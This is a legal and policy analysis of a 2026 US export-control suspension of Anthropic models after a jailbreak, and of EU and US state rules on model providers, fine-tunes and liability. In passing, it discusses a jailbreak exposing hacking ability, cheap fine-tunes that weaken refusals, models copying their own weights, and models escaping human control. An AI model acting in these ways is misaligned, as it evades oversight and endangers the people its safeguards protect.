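A lawsuit filed on 23 June might have answered these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable and sued the government in Washington. In its complaint, Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use the model, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, and that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which a different statute shields from some controls.

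Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on whether hosted access is an export. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had always been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

The outcome leaves Commerce free to send a similar letter to another company at any time, and that company would have to argue the same points from the beginning. If Commerce again withdrew the letter within three weeks, that case might end the same way.

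Legion's contract did not help it much either. The contract probably gave Legion every right against Anthropic to use Fable, but the government had forbidden Anthropic to supply it, and Commerce had promised Legion nothing. The other American customers were in the same position, although many of them may have had no foreign staff.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the first letter, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to offer a gentler approach. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain the planned process in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. Agencies had 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, would use the tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model could then give the government access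 for up to 30 days. After that, the developer would release the model to "trusted partners" chosen with the government before offering it more widely.

Participation is voluntary. The order also provides that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The June letters did not strictly contradict that sentence, although critics have called them inconsistent with it. The sentence limits what officials may do under the order, whereas Lutnick relied on a statute that the order could not repeal. But any developer that read the sentence as a promise that the government would not require licences was proved wrong within a fortnight.

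Kessler explicitly connected the two at the July hearing. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. If a company offers early access after hearing this, its offer is barely voluntary.

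The order does have advantages over a sudden letter. If officials test a model before its launch, the developer can fix any problem they raise without disrupting customers. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this did not prevent the dispute. The test results would need to lead to a clear decision, and in June there was not yet a process for making one.

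### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

On 26 June, the day of Annex A, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers at the government's request, without waiting for a letter. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that only customers approved by the administration could use it. But OpenAI described a small group of partners whose participation it had "shared with the government", which could mean that officials chose the customers, or only that they saw the list and did not object.

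OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". It said it expected to make the model more widely available within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite optimal (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI said Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying out attacks. It acknowledged that combining Sol with other tools might create unforeseen risks.

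This gave the approved customers a valuable head start, but OpenAI had not told everyone else who they were, and the government had not explained how it selected them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written an AI bill, objected that political appointees were "deciding who's in and who's out". Her complaint is about the procedure, so it would apply even if officials had chosen the 20 most suitable customers.

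The uncertainty continued after the immediate dispute ended. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes strong demand among companies for trusted-partner status and confusion about who qualifies. Security firms that want Anthropic's Red Team tier can read which certificates to send, but companies that want to become trusted partners have no comparable guide, so they have reason to spend their effort on lobbying.

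### Was Commerce right to act?

The case for the government rests on speed. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the decision as stopping the exports first and settling the technical argument afterwards. If a jailbreak lets anyone use a model to break into hospitals, attackers could use it throughout a month of public consultation. Export control has long covered software and technical knowledge, so officials used the fastest power they had. Commerce could also say that the requirement worked, because Anthropic improved its safeguards and made new commitments, and customers had both models back in less than three weeks.

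An unnecessary shutdown also does less harm than an irreversible release. Anthropic could switch Fable back on in July, so a short emergency stop suits a hosted model well.

The weakness is in Commerce's decision process, which had no published criteria, so Anthropic could not know in advance which jailbreaks would trigger a licence requirement. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently make a model completely jailbreak-proof, and that applying the June standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. If GPT-5.5 could do the same thing, an attacker could have switched to it, and the order would have protected nobody from the technique that prompted it.

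Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes the selective treatment look worse. When the letter became public, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, celebrated it as proof that he had been right to expel the company. His reaction doesn't show that Lutnick shared his motives, and the relatively quick settlement suggests that Commerce wanted a solution. But Commerce could have easily answered the suspicion of favouritism if it had published its standard and applied it to every developer.

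The developer's servers are a very effective place to enforce export controls on a hosted model. Anthropic withdrew its models worldwide in one evening. If anything, the control was too easy to use, because a single letter interrupted a service that the company says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Some critics doubt that export controls can work on software. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that they need physical chokepoints, such as a port where officials can inspect a crate. That is a good objection to controlling open weights, but not hosted models.

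Defenders in allied countries were among those who lost access. European and other allied officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington, and Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. The 26 June exemption did not reassure them, since the organisations it cleared were American. An allied bank or power company may reasonably conclude that a slightly weaker open model is safer to depend on than a better one that a foreign government can turn off. In that case, the licence requirement would push users towards models that no government or developer can monitor.

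### Who pays when the government stops a model

Anthropic withdrew Fable without anyone having to show that it had caused harm, and the people who lost money were mostly customers. Spencer Fane's advice to company lawyers shows how poorly their contracts covered the loss. Service contracts commonly give customers credits for an outage of a few hours and a right to leave after a very long one, but an 18-day suspension on government orders falls between the two. The firm recommends clauses that reduce fees, require help with moving to another model, and eventually let the customer terminate. It also suggests requiring the developer to disclose any threatened government action.

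A fee clause can compensate a customer for money already paid, but it does not keep the customer's product running. Companies that depend on one model would do better to test a second one in advance.

The government's role in choosing users also affects who is liable for misuse. If an organisation on Annex A had let an intruder use Mythos to attack a hospital, the hospital could have tried to sue the organisation or Anthropic. It would probably have had no claim against Commerce, because putting the organisation on the list was a policy judgement. Officials who approve customers can therefore overrule a developer without sharing its liability. Anthropic might have cited the government's approval in its defence, but a court could still have asked what Anthropic's monitoring had shown.

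### Proposals for a statute

Anthropic, OpenAI's critics in Congress and several of the lawyers who analysed the letters want Congress to write clearer rules. Commerce could improve matters without Congress, as Mayer Brown suggests, by publishing a control that applies to any model above stated technical limits, and its export list has a temporary category for that purpose. But this would not settle the dispute over hosted access, and it would do little about a model that endangers people inside the United States, since no export occurs when an American criminal uses Fable in Ohio.

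Three legislative proposals address the release of dangerous models more directly. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. According to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe.

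Anthropic began circulating its own draft law in October. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only with a judge's approval, and only if there were an imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that developers would also have to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit the models to independent evaluation.

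| | Export letters of June 2026 | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model | The Commerce Department, for foreign nationals | The federal government | The federal government, with a judge's approval |
| What it would have to show | An unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, or a technology essential to national security | That the model is unsafe; negotiators were still discussing the extent of the power | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
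| What review the company would get | A lawsuit after the order takes effect | A challenge in federal court | A judge's decision before the order takes effect |

The two drafts differ mainly in whether the model stays available during the dispute. Under the Senate draft, as Reuters described it, the company would go to court after the government had blocked its model, so a mistaken order would keep a safe model off the market until the court ruled. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until a judge agreed to stop it, so delay would favour the developer. A sensible compromise would be a short emergency order that lapses unless a judge confirms it, since judges can hear urgent applications quickly.

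Anthropic's threshold would probably have prevented the June shutdown. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak revealed a few minor flaws, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even on the government's account, officials would have had to explain to a judge why the danger was imminent when other models could do much the same. Anthropic would benefit from the test it wrote, and "imminent" could be hard to prove for a model that helps attackers gradually, over months. But developers and officials would at least know what question they were arguing over.

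The Senate draft might not have covered the June dispute. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, while the Fable jailbreak concerned hacking. The negotiators also disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

The third proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill that House members introduced in the summer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the House bill.

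Congress had passed none of these by mid-October, when members were away until after the November midterm elections. The Senate negotiators had published no text when Reuters reported on their talks in September, and Anthropic's draft was only a proposal it was showing to lawmakers. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced. Both the Senate draft and Anthropic's would override some state AI laws, which makes agreement harder because states have already legislated where Congress has not.

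## Duties the contract cannot move: the EU AI Act and US state laws

Congress had not passed a law on dangerous AI models by mid-October 2026, but the European Union and three American states had. Under these laws, a company's duties depend on what it does, such as training a model, changing it or supplying it to others. A licensor and a licensee can agree to divide the paperwork and the cost of a fine, but they cannot transfer the duty itself. Cases are difficult when one company trains a model and another changes it, because the duties must then be assigned to one or the other.

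### Who counts as the provider in the EU

The EU AI Act assigns the main duties for large models to the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A company can be a provider even if it offers the model for free or has no office in Europe.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies this definition. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. If a developer uploads its model to someone else's website, the developer is the provider, not the website. If a company releases a model that another company built on its behalf, the company that releases it is the provider.

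A clause declaring the licensee to be the provider would therefore have no effect, but the companies can change who the provider is by changing whom the model is built for and who releases it under its own name. If Google built a model on Apple's behalf and Apple released it in Europe as its own, Apple would be the provider. Apple would then need much information from Google and should ask for it in the contract.

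A company can place a model on the market without releasing it to the public. Offering it through an API or cloud service is enough, and so is copying it onto a customer's computers. A vetted-access programme with a few European customers would normally count. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for other people or affects the rights of people in the EU.

### What a provider has to do

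The duties apply to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

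The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause serious, large-scale harm. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as a systemic risk. The provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties continue for as long as the model is in use.

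A provider can challenge the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones, but not by citing its safeguards, which the Commission treats as part of managing the risk. Anthropic, for example, could not avoid the classification by pointing to Fable's classifiers.

The Commission counts as serious incidents both the theft of a model's weights and cases in which a model copies its own weights to another system. A licensor would have to report such an incident even if its contract with the licensee required both parties to keep security failures confidential.

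### When a fine-tune creates a new provider

A licensee that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the European Commission uses computation as an indicator. By default, the licensee becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

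Suppose a developer trained a model with 3×10²⁵ operations. This is above 10²⁵, so the act presumes systemic risk. A third of the original figure is 10²⁵, which is the threshold for licensees. Two of them fine-tune the model:

- The first licensee uses 10²² operations, about 0.03 per cent of the original figure. It would have to use a thousand times as much to reach the threshold, so it does not become a provider.
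- The second uses 1.2×10²⁵ operations, or 40 per cent of the original figure. It becomes the provider of its version, which also counts as a systemic-risk model. It must notify the Commission and carry out the full set of systemic-risk duties.

A licensee that passes the one-third threshold has lighter duties if the original is an ordinary general-purpose model and the original training and the modification together use no more than 10²⁵ operations. Its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data then need to cover only its own changes and the data it added.

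The second licensee may actually be below the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates of computation with an error of up to 30 per cent, so the true figure could be as low as 0.84×10²⁵. The developer's estimate for the original model could be wrong by as much. A licensee this close to the threshold would be wise to assume that it is a provider.

If a licensee doesn't know how much computation the developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the threshold with a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model, or about 3.3×10²⁴. A licensee that used 5×10²⁴ operations on the model in the example would then be a provider only if the developer had kept its figure secret. Anyone planning a large fine-tune should therefore ask for the figure before signing the licence.

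A company that requests a fine-tune may not legally count as the one modifying the model. The Commission says in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it, and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. When the original provider hosts the tuning service, it keeps the weights, so the tuned version may count as part of its own model, which it must keep assessing for systemic risk. This gives hosts a legal reason to screen training data as well as a commercial one.

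### A small fine-tune can still be dangerous

The one-third test would miss most of the fine-tunes that should worry a regulator. A common rule of thumb is that training computation is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. If the model in the example has 400 billion parameters, fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 2.4×10¹⁸ operations, roughly four million times below the threshold. That much data may be enough to weaken a model's refusals or teach it a narrow skill. On the same model, the first licensee's 10²² operations would be enough to train on about four billion tokens, which is a large project.

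The Commission chose computation as the test because companies can measure it and because most people who adapt a model do nothing dangerous. A test based on hazard would force every small firm that tunes a customer-service chatbot to prove that its version is safe. That burden is a strong reason not to treat every modifier as a provider, but it does less to justify exempting those who set out to train a model for hacking.

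The guidelines leave some room to treat the maker of a small but hazardous fine-tune as a provider. The one-third threshold is only "indicative", and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's capabilities or risk. The European Commission could argue that a fine-tune that removed a model's safeguards met this test despite using very little computation. But the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the threshold more like a fixed rule, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, specifically when they pass one third. A company below the threshold would quote that answer in its defence.

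The original provider may have to deal with the problem instead. The Commission set the threshold partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. This suggests that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. A developer that publishes weights should then test what its model can do after a cheap, hostile fine-tune, as Seger and colleagues recommended in 2023. But the guidelines do not state that duty explicitly.

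Distillation creates another gap. A company that trains a student model on a stronger model's answers does not have to count the computation used to train the stronger model. If the answers are not publicly available, it must count the computation used to generate them, but that is usually far less. A student model could therefore acquire a dangerous skill from a systemic-risk model and still stay below the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission would then have to designate it individually for it to be classified as a systemic-risk model.

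### When the licensor excludes the EU

A licensor outside Europe that does not want to comply with the AI Act may still fall under it. Suppose it supplies a model to an American software firm, which builds the model into a product and sells the product in France. The European Commission treats the model as having reached the EU market when the product does, so the licensor is the model's provider even though it never dealt with a European customer.

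The licensor can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distribution and use of the model in the EU, including its use inside other companies' products. If the software firm sells its product in France despite the exclusion, the firm becomes the provider of the model. Meta's terms for Llama 4's multimodal models may not exclude enough uses, because they let Europeans use products that other companies have built on those models.

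Here a term in the licence does affect who has the statutory duties, but only because the licensor gives up the European market. The software firm would have to summarise training data it has never seen. If the model poses systemic risk, the firm would also have to assess and reduce the risks of a system that someone else built, perhaps without access to the weights. In practice it could comply only with help from the licensor, which has told it to stay out of Europe.

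The rule at least ensures that somebody is responsible for the model. Without it, a licensor could exclude the EU market in its contract but still let its licensees sell there, and the Commission would have nobody to hold responsible.

### What the open-source exemption leaves in place

Providers of some open-source models do not have to keep technical documentation for regulators, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, so it gives little help to developers of the most capable open models.

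To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A licence does not qualify if it sets limits based on the number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Llama 4's limit of 700 million monthly users would fail this test, and Kimi K3's $20 million revenue threshold probably would too.

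The Commission allows some safety restrictions, unlike the Open Source Initiative, whose definition allows no restrictions on use. A licence may forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular groups. A developer can therefore forbid the use of its model for making malware without losing the open-source exemption, and a narrowly written Responsible AI Licence might also qualify. The provider may verify users' identities, but it may not unfairly discriminate against people because of their country of origin.

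### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

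The first months of enforcement would be a poor guide to how strict the Commission will become. It promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" that starts with informal contact, and it must protect the trade secrets it obtains, so a provider could be answering its questions for months before licensees hear about it. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 4, also have until August 2027 to comply.

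Providers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice. Those that don't must explain their own methods and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A licensee that builds on a model can also complain to the Commission that the provider has broken the act. A small software firm might do this when a licensor refuses to provide documentation it needs, since it would not have to pay for a lawsuit.

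A recall order would work on a hosted model but not on weights that people have already downloaded, so the Commission would do better to intervene before an open release. The Commission already encourages providers to cooperate informally during training.

### Compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets regulators punish a provider. Injured people can seek compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers harm from defective products and doesn't require them to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and member states implement it through national laws.

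The directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over a network. This avoids Google and Character.AI's argument in *Garcia* that the chatbot app was a service. A file of weights alone is harder to classify, because the directive does not treat pure information as a product. But the weights would probably count as a component once a company builds them into an application, since a component can be intangible.

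A component maker is liable if its component is defective, makes the finished product defective, and was included with the product manufacturer's consent. It has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. Suppose a software firm builds a medical chatbot on a licensed model, and a patient dies from a dose the chatbot recommended. If the error came from the model, the patient's family could have a claim against both the firm and the model's developer. If the firm had supplied a faulty drug table and set the model to follow it, the developer would have a good defence.

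When both companies are liable, the family can claim the full amount from either, whatever the companies have agreed between themselves. The family would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death, but a court can order a company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect if the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Breaches of the AI Act might count, in which case a provider could end up paying damages as well as regulatory fines.

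The Commission's guidelines explicitly do not apply to liability law, and the directive treats modified products very differently. Under the directive, a company becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where no safety law sets a threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or worsens an existing one. A fine-tune of 10²² operations could meet both conditions, so the first licensee in the example might avoid the AI Act's duties and still be liable as a manufacturer for the harm its version caused.

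The original developer may also be liable. Under the directive, a modification is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries it out, authorises it or consents to it. An injured person could argue that a licence to fine-tune is a form of consent. That argument would be convincing if the developer had reviewed and approved a customer's project, as the host of a tuning service does, but less so if it had published the weights under the MIT licence and never heard of the person who changed them. Courts will have to decide what counts as consent. Until they do, a developer that licenses fine-tuning should define which changes it allows.

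Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. If an intruder used a model to break into a hospital's computer systems, the hospital could not use the directive to recover its costs, but a patient whose operation went wrong during the attack might be able to claim. The intruder's crime would not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product had also caused the injury. The patient would find it hardest to show that finding flaws for anyone who asks makes a model defective, since security firms buy the model to find flaws.

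The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A student who posts a fine-tuned model online for free would usually be exempt, but a company that builds the student's model into a paid product would be liable for the whole product.

### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted the first of these state laws, SB 53, in September 2025. It is a reduced version of SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed a year earlier, and most of it took effect in January 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor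 of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), he was promoting a state-led national framework in the absence of a federal law.

The three laws rely mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new model, it must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, so the main limits in a licence become public. In New York and Illinois, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

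Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit from 2028. California's legislators had considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement to satisfy opponents, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. Under the Illinois law, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with confidential parts removed. A licensee could use the report to check some of the promises that Anthropic or OpenAI currently asks customers to take on trust.

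These laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack on one hospital directed by a human intruder would probably not qualify. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so Anthropic could not have relied on them in its dispute with the Pentagon.

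### Who is the developer under the state laws?

The states impose the duties on whoever trained the model. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has almost the same definitions, and California uses the same computation threshold.

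According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's threshold counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or other material change. The EU instead compares the fine-tune's compute with the original model's. The two fine-tunes of the 3×10²⁵ model show how much this difference matters.

| | Fine-tune with 10²² operations | Fine-tune with 1.2×10²⁵ operations |
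|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The licensee is not a provider under the one-third test | The licensee is a provider, with systemic-risk duties |
| Product Liability Directive | The licensee may be a manufacturer if the change adds to the hazard | The same |
| State laws | The total is about 3×10²⁵, so the model is below the threshold | The total is 4.2×10²⁵, so the model is below the threshold |

The state rule is harder to apply when a second company's training takes a model over the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9.5×10²⁵ operations and a licensee adds 10²⁵, for a total of 1.05×10²⁶. The result is a frontier model, but it is unclear who its frontier developer is. The original developer never reached the threshold. New York's definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used", and the licensee used less than a tenth of the total. The licensee could argue that the act does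 not apply to it, and New York could reply that the act requires the licensee to count the original run as well. Illinois would have a better case than New York because its definition does not specify whose computing power counts.

The same uncertainty applies to a start-up that buys access to the weights of a very large model and spends a few thousand dollars training it to write exploits. Even if it is a frontier developer, it is unlikely to be a large one. In New York and Illinois it would then have to publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents, but the main civil penalties apply only to large developers. The laws would therefore do little to deter a small company from fine-tuning a model in hazardous ways.

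A licence can trigger the original developer's duties. In New York and Illinois, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Delivering the weights to a single licensee counts as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If a developer gave a licensee early access for evaluation and the licensee then tested the model on the public, as Microsoft did with GPT-4 in India, the developer could argue that it had not yet deployed the model. The licensee might have no duty to publish anything because it had not trained the model.

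Developers may also know little about incidents involving modified versions of their models. When New York's governor signed the original act, she said in a statement that an incident report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge (reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). This implies that a developer may have to report harm from someone else's version of its model, although the amended act does not contain the same wording.

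### What happens when a developer sells the model

An earlier version of New York's RAISE bill, numbered S6953-A on the State Senate's website, would have let a developer pass its responsibilities to a buyer by transferring all its intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it. An exclusive licence would not have met this test, because the licensor remains the owner. Neither would a sale in which the developer kept the right to use the model.

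The amended act has no such clause, and neither does Illinois's. New York and Illinois only require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it whenever a model changes owners. Otherwise, New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year.

This leaves a gap, because a buyer that has not trained a frontier model does not fit the definition of a frontier developer. If a company bought the weights of a dangerous model in a bankruptcy auction and offered it to the public unchanged, it could argue that the duty to publish a safety plan stayed with the bankrupt seller. The states could reply that each act sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure. But neither act defines a large frontier model, and the duty to file applies only to large frontier developers. The earlier clause would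 have been clearer. The states could restore it and extend it to anyone who buys the weights and controls their use, even if the seller formally keeps some rights.

### SB 1047 and responsibility for derivatives

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have held the original developer responsible for much of what other people did with its model. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with fewer than 3×10²⁵ operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a copy with more operations than that, and spent over $10 million doing so, would have become the developer of the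 new version.

This rule would have covered the small, hazardous fine-tunes that the EU's one-third test misses. Before publishing weights, a company would have had to consider how easily a stranger could remove the safeguards, because it would still have been partly responsible for the stranger's version. Many supporters of open models opposed the bill for this reason. A developer can test for foreseeable misuse but cannot supervise everyone who downloads a file, so the safest response might have been to publish nothing. The bill would have required only reasonable care, which partly answers that objection, but nobody could be sure how a court would apply that standard to a model with millions of copies.

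SB 53 and the laws modelled on it avoid the problem by mainly requiring developers to disclose what they do. They are easier to comply with as a result, but much less useful to someone who suffers harm. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Neither law gives an injured person a right to sue over a violation.

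Both states preserve people's existing claims, such as negligence. New York also allows a large developer to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, so a licensor could blame a licensee that removed the model's safeguards. But if the developer had promised in its published safety plan to vet its customers and had not done so, a hospital suing it could quote the promise in court.
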